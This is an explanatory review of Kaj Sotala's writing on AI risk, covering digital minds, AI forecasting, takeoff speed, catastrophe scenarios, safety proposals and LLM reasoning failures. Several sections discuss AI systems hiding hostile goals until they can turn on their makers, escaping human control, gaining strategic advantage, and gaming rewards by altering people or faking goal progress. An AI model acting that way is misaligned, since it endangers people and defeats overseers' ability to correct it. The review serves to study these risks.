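# Kaj Sotala's writing on AI risk and models of the mind

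## Who is Kaj Sotala, and what did the early papers say about digital minds?

Kaj Sotala is a Finnish writer and researcher known for papers on how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and for essays, chiefly the series "Multiagent Models of Mind", that describe the human mind as a set of interacting parts. The early papers are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain that matters. Takeoff is the period, short or long, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many of the essays since 2025 are about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train first to predict text and then to converse and carry out tasks.

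Sotala studied at the University of Helsinki and from early on wrote on a personal blog, in an online journal under the name xuenay, and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. LessWrong readers saw a draft of the digital-minds paper, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, before it went to a journal. Sotala's publication list, *Academic Papers*, begins with conference talks on the dangers of AGI in 2009 and 2010. By 2012 Sotala was working with the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lists it as Sotala's affiliation. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, referred to Sotala's time there as past.

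Sotala next worked at the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, lists Sotala as a researcher there, with a recommended $20,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute for work on teaching AI human-like concepts. Sotala published papers on the speed of AI development and on catastrophe in 2017 and 2018.

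After that, Sotala worked more on psychology. In *Why I no longer identify as transhumanist*, Sotala (2024) recalled once hoping that nanotechnology, life extension and AI would solve most of humanity's problems. But little seemed to be happening, and Sotala could contribute little to what was. In *Moving to Substack + You can now get me to write more*, Sotala (2025) described dividing the working week between emotional coaching and a local startup from about the start of 2022. In that July 2025 post, Sotala also announced the end of the startup job and the start of paid subscriptions on Substack, a newsletter platform where Sotala had already been posting for a year. Most essays still appear on LessWrong once they are free.

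### What a digital mind could do that a person cannot

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) defines a digital mind as a mind that runs on a computer. It might be an upload (a once-human mind moved into software) or an AGI with little resemblance to human psychology. Sotala measures such minds by their "optimization power", a general ability to achieve goals that depends on allies and resources as well as on intelligence. Sotala sees the danger in digital minds that have goals very different from humanity's and, together, more optimization power than humanity. The rest of the paper lists advantages that could give them that power.

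Hardware is the simplest. A mind running at twice the speed of a brain would live through two seconds for each of ours, and even one that ran 10% faster would gain more than a month of extra thinking every year. Adding processors that work side by side helps less, because some steps have to wait for others. Sotala uses Amdahl's law here. If a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

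1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If *f* is 0.9, a thousand processors make the program only about ten times faster, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before. The spare capacity might instead let the mind weigh more considerations at once or follow several trains of thought.

A digital mind that can read and change its own code could improve itself. It could replace a slow algorithm with a better one, and Sotala cites a case in which better algorithms contributed more than faster hardware. On a production planning benchmark, performance rose by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from faster machines and 43,000 from better algorithms. The mind could also remove boredom and fatigue, or design new mental modules, such as a "codic cortex" (Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase) that would recognise two differently written programs as the same computation,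 much as human vision recognises a blue object as blue under changing light. If each improvement made the next one easier to find, the result would be what the literature calls recursive self-improvement. Sotala also saw a risk that a mind might change itself so that it only seems to be reaching its goals, and then have no wish to repair the fault.

Digital minds' first advantage in cooperation is that they can be copied. Suppose a hospital has one outstanding radiologist and needs a hundred. If they are people, the first can't transfer their skill to the others. Each of the others needs nine months of gestation and then two or three decades of upbringing and study, and Sotala puts the cost of raising an American child to 18 at between $216,000 and $252,000. If the radiologist is a digital mind, someone pays for the training once. The other ninety-nine cost only their hardware, and they start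 work with the same experience and the same blind spots. LLMs already work this way. Training one is expensive, but running a second copy takes only more machines.

Sotala estimated how many copies of a digital mind could run on a network of hijacked computers. If the network were no larger than the biggest that malware authors had built, each machine were a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012, and a mind needed 10¹³ operations per second, the network could run about 12,000 copies. The figure depends heavily on how much computation a mind needs, and the same paper's estimates for running an upload go up to 10²⁵ operations per second, a trillion times more.

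Thousands of copies of a mind matter less if they don't cooperate. Large groups of people struggle to cooperate even on shared aims because each member gains by leaving the work to others. Identical minds with one goal and no self-interest would not have that problem, but copying a mind does not by itself remove its self-interest. Sotala acknowledges that uploads might cooperate no better than we do, and would then drive down one another's wages until a copy earned just enough to pay for its hardware. So the argument for perfect cooperation applies to minds designed without self-interest, and perhaps to uploads who accept their own deletion as long as other copies survive. Copies might also misunderstand each other less and share skills they have already learned.

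The paper also describes human handicaps. People swap hard questions for easier ones without noticing, and they defend socially useful beliefs whether or not they are true. They tend to imagine other minds as human, which would make a strange digital mind hard to predict.

In Sotala's view, how much of the catalogue would come true depends on how fast hardware grows and how easily minds can be modified. If hardware advances faster than software, the first digital minds would have far more computing power than they need. The case for easy modification is weaker. In the paper, Sotala imagines an AGI that its builders made easy to understand and that can read its own design documents, but he concedes that improvement could be slow if intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. LLMs have no such documents. Their abilities come from training on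 data, and even their developers do not fully understand the result, so copying has so far proved a much safer prediction than self-redesign from a blueprint.

The paper also addresses James Bach's objection that corporations and governments are already agents more powerful than any individual, so AGI would not be different in kind. Sotala answered that an organisation can gain parallel power by adding people, but cannot make them think faster or give them new mental modules. It also loses efficiency as it grows, and small interest groups can capture it. This reply is fair, but it relies on advantages whose size is in doubt.

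Other writers of the time often based their arguments on a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI becomes the dominant power before people can react. Sotala thought it wise to prepare for that case because it leaves the least time, but complained that arguing over whether it was plausible distracted people from slower dangers. Digital minds might stay weak for years until a breakthrough strengthened them, or keep each other in check until something upset the balance. The paper assigns no probabilities to any of these scenarios.

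### Joining brains

Copies of an upload would still be separate minds. The companion paper, *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012), examined whether minds could merge and proposed a route that starts from medical implants. Harri Valpola was then a computer scientist at Aalto University in Finland. In one example, an economist and a physicist whose minds were joined could notice a link between their fields that neither would have known to ask the other about.

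Sotala and Valpola start from the split brain. About 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the human brain, and when surgeons cut them, each half has its own knowledge and attention. Conversely, connecting two people's brains with enough fibres should produce a single mind. They thought this possible in principle but unattractive, because the joined mind could attend to only one thing at a time and the two people would lose access to each other's knowledge if they were separated.

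They preferred using an "exocortex", a prosthetic extension of the brain. After a person received the device, it and the brain would learn to work together over months or perhaps years. As the cortex aged, the device could take over its functions. Two people with these devices could then link them, at first to exchange images or memories, and later to share one store of knowledge while keeping separate streams of attention.

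The plan rests on three assumptions about the cortex, the brain's outer layer:

- **One algorithm.** Most cortical areas run variations of the same basic procedure, so that engineers would not have to decipher hundreds. When experimenters routed signals from the eyes of young animals into the area that normally handles sound, it developed visual representations. Mice with an added gene for a third colour pigment learned to use it.
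- **Attention by competition.** Each area holds rival interpretations of its input, and the one with most support from neighbouring areas wins. A device that followed the same rule, with enough connections, would take part in the person's attention as another piece of cortex does.
- **Movable memories.** The brain already shifts long-term memories from the hippocampus to the cortex without the person noticing, so knowledge might migrate into a device too.

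The rewiring experiments are good evidence that young cortex can learn to handle many kinds of input, but they don't show what the algorithm is. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that adult cortex is much less flexible. An adult who loses the area for colour vision stays colour-blind, while a small child probably would not. They attribute this to specialisation over a lifetime, and list the uniformity of the algorithm among their open questions. They also estimated that joining minds would take at least millions of connections, while the implant they cite for controlling a robotic hand had 96 electrodes. They were optimistic to call this difference a matter of scaling up existing techniques.

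Sotala and Valpola imagine two people, Albert and Bob, merging into "Albob", who remembers both lives. According to one family of philosophical views, a person survives wherever their memories and psychology continue, so Albob is both men. Other versions add that two people cannot both survive as the same later person, so Albob is someone new, and Albert and Bob have ceased to exist. Sotala and Valpola do not choose between these views, but they predict that Albob would feel like both men, and that the feeling of being a particular person would fade with each further merger.

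The paper's boldest claim is that selection might leave most of humanity indifferent to personal identity. An employer who can copy workers will copy the best one, so a 0.1% edge in skill could become a multimillionfold advantage in numbers. If minds that care little about their own identity merge more readily and work better for it, they could come to dominate. For this to happen, copying must be cheap, merging must raise productivity, and laws must fail to prevent it. Sotala and Valpola raise the possibility of a ban, doubt that it would hold if the gains were large, and leave open whether the outcome would be desirable.

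### The study of AI predictions

Both papers cite forecasts of when digital minds might arrive. In the same year, Sotala and Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how reliable such forecasts are. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI, dating back to the 1950s, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

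Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a prediction gave a 50% likelihood, and the median for a group of experts. If someone had predicted only partial AI, or superintelligence, by a certain date, he used that date without adjusting it. The forecasting project AI Impacts later pointed out a drawback of this method, which is that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can become dates fifty years apart.

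The resulting dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, including 21 of the 62 that the paper attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 it attributed to non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, but the paper gave this too much weight, because only predictions with fairly short horizons could have failed by 2012. The data gave little support to a popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason to expect poor results before looking at any data, because experts judge well when they get quick feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever received any. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*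 (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined five well-known cases, including the Dartmouth conference that launched the field.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded from the similarity of the two groups that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this conclusion did not hold up. Grace (2016) observed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, written for AI Impacts, that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The analysis had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight entries. An expert who built a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison.

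Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field, and this time the groups differed. The share of predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for AGI researchers, 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 entries, the median date for predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The samples are small. The gap may only reflect who chooses to work on AGI, and it doesn't show which group judged better.

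In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction, explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about the coding, and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because they had published their data. Sotala argued that the broader conclusion, that AI experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive, still held: experts disagree widely with one another, many past predictions have proved false, and research on expertise gives little reason to expect skill at this task. That seems right, because Grace counted only about ten clearly doubtful labels among the 95, too few to account for disagreements of half a century, and the argument from missing feedback never depended on the spreadsheet. These are reasons to put wide error bars around any predicted date, early or late. However, the study can no longer be used to judge whether AI researchers forecast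 better than laypeople.

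## How quickly could AI surpass people, and how could that end in catastrophe?

The 2012 list of digital advantages left open how far ahead of people an AI could get, and how soon. Sotala took up both questions in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2017). Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early theorists of AI risk, had argued that an AI might rapidly surpass people and come to dominate humanity. Bostrom classes such a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on his book.

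Sceptics answered that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Small errors in a weather model, for example, grow with time, so forecasting further ahead can take exponentially more measurements. Sotala accepted that such limits exist but saw no reason to think people are anywhere near them.

To compare people with machines, Sotala used a definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, the agent receives an observation and a reward after each action. The more reward it collects across all possible environments, with simple ones weighted more heavily, the more intelligent it is. On this view, intelligence is largely prediction, because the agent has to learn from as few observations as possible which actions will bring reward.

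### What research on expertise suggests

AI research had no theory of how machines acquire such skill, so Sotala looked at how people do. In the psychologist Gary Klein's account, expert decisions begin with recognition. A firefighter sees a typical garage fire and knows at once which cues to watch, what should happen next and what to do. In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire to little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement nobody had suspected was there. In an unfamiliar situation, an expert may instead have to mentally simulate how things got this way and what each action would change. Sotala therefore divided skilled thought into pattern recognition and simulation, and asked how far an AI could improve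 on each.

Both depend on feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters become good because they soon find out when they are wrong, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often don't get that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala had made the same point about people who forecast AI. In some cases no amount of practice would help, such as in predicting how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

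For simulation, the main evidence is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting contest, the Good Judgment Project. Contestants put probabilities on events such as a North Korean missile launch, and Tetlock's team graded them by Brier score. For a yes-or-no question the score is

2(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.5. In the first year the best contestants, the "superforecasters", averaged 0.25 and the others 0.37. In the second year the superforecasters reached 0.07, which is what someone would score by always putting about 81% on the right answer. They also predicted events 300 days away better than the others predicted events 100 days away, and on most questions they had no special expertise.

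Sotala took this to mean that modest improvements in method can greatly increase foresight. People's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six steps, a limit that Klein tentatively attributed to working memory. An AI might track thousands of variables, pursue several sub-questions at once and correct an explicit model whenever the model failed.

The argument about pattern recognition is that a field's predictability depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. By 2015, software using only people's Facebook "likes" could judge their personalities slightly better than their friends could.

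It is harder to say how fast an AI could acquire all this. Sotala pointed out that the size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs limit human intelligence, and that it would be a coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful at the same point. Even among the most able 1% of people, more ability seems to help. In a long-running American study of gifted children, 32% of the top quarter of that group later earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter.

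The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala replied that chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live ones, and that an AI could test its predictions against the enormous record of human behaviour on the internet. LLMs largely support his reply, since they acquired broad competence mainly from recorded text. But they needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas Sotala had thought that an AI might also learn from less data than a person needs.

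The paper cautiously concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that nobody can rule out it gaining significant real-world abilities in a relatively short time. The evidence supports little beyond that. Differences between people show that it is possible to surpass the average person, but not how quickly a machine would do so. The paper also notes that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance three to five years out, which would be a problem for any AI with a long-term plan to take over the world.

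### How little power a catastrophe takes

Such a takeover would require a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power over everyone else to take complete control of the world. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a fast takeoff as critical to Bostrom's case that a superintelligence would gain this advantage. Existing institutions have no time to react if takeoff lasts days or hours, but they may well keep the AI in check if it lasts decades.

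In the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Sotala argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to take over the world. For example, an AI might launch an attack that killed most of humanity but also destroyed the AI. This would be a catastrophe even though the AI never controlled the world. Sotala therefore introduced the concept of a major strategic advantage, which is enough power to cause a global catastrophe but not enough to take complete control. An AI might reach that level well before superintelligence, because a few dangerous abilities could be enough.

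The lower bar also means that an AI with hostile goals might turn on its makers before it is sure of winning. On the usual account, it would cooperate until then. Sotala pointed out in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) that such an AI might not be aiming for world domination. It might want only more freedom to act, or protection against stronger AIs it expects to arrive later. It might also misjudge its chances, act too early and kill "merely" hundreds of millions of people.

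The chapter begins from what security engineers call the security mindset. They look at a working system and ask how a determined attacker could break it. Sotala wanted people who work on AI to do the same, and not to treat a plausible plan for getting things right as proof of safety. So the chapter collects routes to disaster. The summary in Pablo Stafforini's bibliography lists four ways for AI to become powerful enough:

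- **Hardware overhang.** Hardware has run ahead of software, as the 2012 paper imagined.
- **Speed explosion.** Fast-thinking AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and design the next generation sooner.
- **Intelligence explosion.** An AI improves itself recursively.
- **Collective takeoff.** Many AIs together gain power that none of them has alone.

Power could also pass to AI without an intelligence explosion. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala 2016), one of the blog posts behind the chapter, describes a scenario in which AIs gradually take over more of the economy and people have more and more reason to hand them control.

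### Do the routes add up?

"Disjunctive" means that any one of the routes is enough for disaster, so a critic who refutes the intelligence explosion has removed only one of them. How much the rest add depends on how they are related. Take five routes, each with a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.41,

or 41%. If they are fully correlated, so that either all five occur or none does, it is still 10%.

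The real case lies in between, because the routes share causes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that building AI with safe goals turns out to be very hard. If it does, each of the five routes has an independent 50% chance of happening, and otherwise none can happen. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%. Sotala's scenarios also look correlated, since success on one route makes success on another more likely. Sotala stressed that they were not mutually exclusive, and gave the example of an AI that gains power gradually and then finds a way to make itself far more powerful.

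A second correction goes in the same direction. To do harm, an AI needs both a dangerous ability and enough freedom from human control to use it. The chapter describes several ways the AI might gain that freedom, including some in which people grant it. If the ability and the freedom each had a 41% chance and were independent, the chance of both would be about 17%.

Critics are therefore right that such lists of scenarios can inflate an estimate of the risk. A reader may give each vivid story a probability of a few per cent and add these up without asking whether the total is credible. But it is still a mistake to dismiss the whole danger because one scenario looks implausible, and the chapter is most useful for exposing that mistake. It is less useful for deciding what to do. In the LessWrong discussion of the summary, Sotala assumed that there were ways to reduce these risks but found it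 hard to name them, because a regulation that suited one scenario would depend on details that nobody yet knew.

### One AI or a society of them

The philosopher Magnus Vinding disputes the idea that a lone AI could outgrow humanity. He thinks the ability to achieve goals lies mostly in society as a whole. No single person could make a computer from raw materials, and neither could an AI as clever as any person. It would depend on people's tools and knowledge, and would usually do better by trading with people than by fighting them.

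Sotala replied to this objection in a 2017 blog post on individual and collective takeoff. He argued that an AI working alone would struggle to get tacit knowledge from documents, because it is know-how that people use but have never written down. AIs with jobs throughout the economy could learn it by doing, and copies could share whatever one of them had learned. If they also thought and communicated faster than people, they would eventually gain more from trading with each other than with us. A community of AIs might therefore become as capable as human society, even if no single member did.

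A takeover is still possible on this account, but it would be much slower. Firms and governments would see an economy of AIs growing and have time to respond. AIs that trade with one another also need not be allies, and those with conflicting goals might restrain one another.

### The reasoning failures of 2025

All of this assumes that AI will become generally capable, and in 2025 Sotala doubted that LLMs would get there soon. Many people had just come to believe that AGI was near because of the first reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering (80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*). In April, Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) described simple tasks on which leading models failed.

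One was a sliding puzzle with six named tiles and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. Sotala asked five models for the smallest number of moves from one arrangement to another. The answer is 15. Each move shifts one tile by one square, and the tiles' distances from their targets add up to 15 squares, so no solution can be shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost track of the board, and tiles vanished and reappeared in its diagrams. The other four models moved tiles diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move answer and described it as "carefully reasoned and optimized". But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

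Claude made similar mistakes in fiction. It gave a two- or three-year-old character thoughts that it judged, in a fresh conversation, to fit a child of four to seven. In another story, federal agents posed as health inspectors to get into a hospital, although they could have used their own legal authority. A commenter pointed out that real officers do sometimes pose as members of other agencies. A young character on a planet of near-immortals acquired "centuries" of experience, and a woman left an object in her jacket in the closet but later touched it in her pocket. Claude could often fix such errors once Sotala pointed them out.

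Sotala's diagnosis drew on Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer whose *A Bear Case* predicted that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI. According to Ruthenis, people build a detailed model of the problem in front of them, while an LLM retrieves the closest "template" from its training and fills in the details. Stories usually give their characters adult self-awareness, so the LLM gives the toddler some too. Sotala concluded that LLMs lacked some quality of "actually looking at the problem", and that good benchmark scores concealed this.

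Several commenters thought the diagnosis went too far. People are also bad at applying what they have learned to new problems, and it is hard to tell a basic inability from unreliability that will fade as models improve. Within days, readers reported that newer OpenAI models had solved the puzzle, in at least one case by writing a search program. Sotala had said in advance that such a success would not be evidence against the diagnosis, because developers can train a model on any particular task. That is reasonable, but it makes the diagnosis hard to refute. The better test, which Sotala also named, is whether generalisation starts improving with model size at the old rate again.

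Sotala began with about 70% confidence that reasoning models would not change the picture. A commenter argued that developers could still scale up reasoning training a great deal. While replying, Sotala thought of simple habits a model could learn that might help, such as checking each instruction in turn or asking whether anything in a draft contradicted an earlier passage. By the end of the reply, Sotala's confidence had dropped to "something like 30% at most". Sotala also softened the post's main claim. It originally opened with the claim that current approaches won't get us to AGI, as LessWrong's audio version still does, but the written version now adds "without some new breakthroughs".

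### How the forecast fared

The post predicted that models would keep improving on benchmarks, and on mathematics, programming and logic tasks whose answers a computer can check, but would not produce many novel results or generalise beyond those fields. The models did keep improving on these tasks, but the prediction about novel results was wrong, at least in mathematics. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had spent several weeks on (quoted in Willison, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had also solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems more or less autonomously, and that to the best of current knowledge the result was not already in the literature. However, an AI solution to another Erdős problem turned out to be essentially identical to a published one.

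In a 2017 paper, Sotala observed that theorem-proving programs could identify valid steps but not which ones were worth taking. He suggested that combining these programs with learned intuition might eventually produce superhuman mathematical ability.

The prediction about other fields has more support. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks. The best attempts to measure this weakness are odd experiments, such as a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. AI fiction has improved more than the post implied it would. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #176 Part 1* that Yudkowsky found giant mistakes in Claude Fable 5's plots but still thought it a big step up from older models.

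AI models have also improved at simple reasoning. Kirgis (2026) reported in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that models had, for the first time, roughly reached human level on SimpleBench, a set of simple reasoning tasks. A year and a half earlier, models had scored about half as well. Kirgis warned that developers can tune models to such tests, a worry Sotala shared.

The remaining, narrower argument is that skill on problems with checkable answers carries over poorly to messier work. 80,000 Hours lists the nature of this gap as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. If the gap lasts, an AI is less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because running the world is very messy work. The gap offers less protection against a major strategic advantage, for which an AI might need only a few dangerous skills.

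## Which ways of making AI safe did Sotala examine, and would they prevent extreme suffering?

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys what researchers had proposed for keeping AGI from doing serious harm. Sotala wrote it with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. MIRI published the first version in 2013, five years before Sotala's chapter on disjunctive scenarios, and the journal *Physica Scripta* put a later version online in December 2014. The MIRI report ran to 82 pages with over 250 references, and Sotala claimed in a blog post to have written "the vast majority of it".

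The survey counts a proposal as a full solution only if it would make nearly all AGIs safe or stop the unsafe ones from doing much damage. One careful team building a safe AGI is not enough if a careless team can build a dangerous one. Most proposals fall short of this standard, and few receive an enthusiastic verdict.

### Laws, barriers and design

The survey begins with what society could do, including nothing. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought doing nothing made sense only for someone confident that AGI was very remote or harmless, that no useful work was possible yet, or that human extinction would not matter. They compared the problem with asteroid impacts, which people think worth studying even though a high estimate puts the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next century below 0.1%. AGI within a century seemed far more likely.

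The economist Robin Hanson thought law could protect people. If AGIs respect property rights, people could live on their wealth as pensioners do, even after their labour has lost its value. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy answered with an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Horses could always have found work at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed. The comparison is imperfect, since horses never owned anything. But Sotala and Yampolskiy added that much cleverer AGIs could talk people out of their property through legal trades. They concluded that a legal order would protect people only if some powerful AGIs already shared human values and enforced it.

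They supported regulation, largely because the alternative might be an arms race, which they considered one of the worst possible scenarios. They were unsure what form regulation should take. Nobody has a clear definition of AGI, every country would gain by cheating, and developers who thought the fears were exaggerated might follow only the letter of the rules. They dismissed outright bans because they knew of no case of humanity permanently giving up a technology with so many uses.

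External constraints limit what an AGI can reach or do, whatever its goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw them as a first line of defence against systems of limited intelligence. With cheap, ready-made tools, even a careless team might take some precautions, though it might then think it had done enough. Such constraints are not reliable against a superintelligence, and owners will be tempted to loosen them because an AGI that acts freely is more useful.

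The same temptation weakens one proposal for an AGI's internal design, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. A trading firm that waits for a person to approve each order loses to a firm that doesn't. Even a pure oracle can in effect make the decisions if people stop questioning its advice, as some researchers feared would happen with APACHE, a program that advised doctors. The survey therefore treats oracles as a stepping stone. Later events support that judgement. Developers first offered LLMs to the public mainly as chatbots, and within a few years they were selling agents that write and run code.

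In reinforcement learning, a system learns to take the actions that earn it the most reward. Sotala and Yampolskiy called this unworkable as a way to make AGI safe. Bill Hibbard once proposed using human happiness as the reward, but withdrew the idea because an AGI could then earn more by altering people to be maximally happy, even against their will. More generally, the method is safe only while people control the reward.

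Their first choice for the long run was a value learner, an AI that would learn what people value and act on it. In one version, it starts with many hypotheses about human values and looks for those that best match what people want. Value learning appealed to them because people care about so many things that any short list will leave some out. Yudkowsky's example is an AGI with every human value except the love of novelty. It might fill the solar system with minds that repeat a single, highly satisfying experience for ever.

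Yudkowsky's proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The survey notes that working out how everyone's values would develop might take enormous computing power, and that the AI would have to behave safely long before it finished.

Their second choice was an AGI with a human-like mind, which might be easier to build but less reliable, given how often people abuse power. Whatever the design, they wanted mathematical proofs that an AGI's changes to itself would leave its goals intact. They admitted that such proofs hold only if their assumptions do. Attackers have, for example, broken communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs did not describe how people used the protocols in practice.

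For the medium term, they saw promise in regulation, confinement, oracles and enhancing human abilities, for example by uploading. They also liked "motivational weaknesses", such as goals so easily satisfied that the AGI would gain little by seizing power. These could help a cautious team, but would not stop others from building an unsafe AGI.

The LessWrong announcement of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* recommended the survey both as a guide for researchers and as an introduction for newcomers, and an edited version appeared as two book chapters in 2017. The survey is still a useful overview of the ideas available in 2013, but it is out of date as a guide to current practice. It does not cover Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out too late to be included. It also described regulation of AGI as unlikely in the near future, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties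 on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

The larger change is technical. Much of the survey is about AGIs whose builders choose their goals and write them into the code. LLM developers instead shape behaviour through training, including reinforcement learning on people's ratings of the answers. So the industry adopted a method that the survey had rejected. The survey warned that a system trained by reward may behave well in every test but differently in a situation nobody tested, and the method's success in making chatbots helpful does not refute that warning.

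### Would an AI think in human concepts?

An AI that learns human values can't respect people's rights if its idea of a right differs from theirs. Earlier writers had worried that even "stay within this lead box" would be hard to define for an AI. *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI* (Sotala 2015) suggested that nobody might need to define such concepts. The human brain seems to form its concepts with a fairly small set of rules, and an AI built to use similar rules might arrive at similar concepts.

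The paper names several reasons why this could fail. Human thought depends on having a body, some of our concepts may be leftovers of evolution, and people settle the meaning of other concepts socially. The meaning of a word like "rights" has changed as people argued about it, and an AI that learned alone would miss those arguments. Sotala's draft abstract called these difficulties "complications". After a reader objected that the paper treated them as core problems, Sotala changed this to "major challenges".

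A few months later, Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, considered whether different learners might converge on the same concepts even without similar rules. The evidence came from word embeddings, in which a program represents each word as a long list of numbers. Researchers had trained programs on tasks such as telling valid sentences from invalid ones, and found that relationships between words had turned into arithmetic:

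king − man + woman ≈ queen.

The programs learned about gender without explicit instruction because they needed it to reject sentences such as "the king sat on her throne". Other researchers trained programs to place pictures in the same space as words. One program trained without any pictures of cats still placed such pictures near the words for cats.

Sotala recognised that these programs unsurprisingly divided up the world as people do, since they had learned from human language, and that an AI that learned about the world by its own means might not. One commenter argued that any task has a single best way to organise the data, so good learners must end up alike. Sotala replied that this also assumes that the same organisation is best for brain cells and for computers, and that evolution brought the brain close to it. The second assumption seemed doubtful to Sotala for recent skills such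 as abstract mathematics.

To find out, Sotala proposed borrowing a method from neuroscience. Researchers scan people's brains while they look at apples and bananas, and train a program to tell the scans apart. They then test the program on scans of people touching the fruit. If it still does better than chance, seeing and touching the fruit must produce some shared pattern of brain activity. In one experiment, Shinkareva and colleagues showed 12 people the names and drawings of tools and dwellings. A program trained on the other participants' brain responses to the names could reliably sort the remaining person's responses to the drawings into tools and dwellings for 8 of the 12 people.

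Sotala wanted to make the same comparison between a person and an AI by checking whether the brain's pattern for "cat" could be translated into the AI's. Developers might also train an AI so that its internal patterns stayed readable to a program that had learned from human brains. The grant application that Kumar summarises proposed related experiments, which would use deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to teach AI "moral concepts". The brain-scan result is encouraging but coarse, because telling hammers from houses falls far short of showing that two people, let alone a person and a machine, mean the same thing by "well-being".

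Sotala's favourable case has become the normal one with LLMs, because the most capable AI systems now learn largely from human writing. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they learn human concepts but apply them unevenly. For example, Claude failed to use a concept it had when it made its mistake about the fictional toddler. The later gains on SimpleBench suggest that such lapses have become less common.

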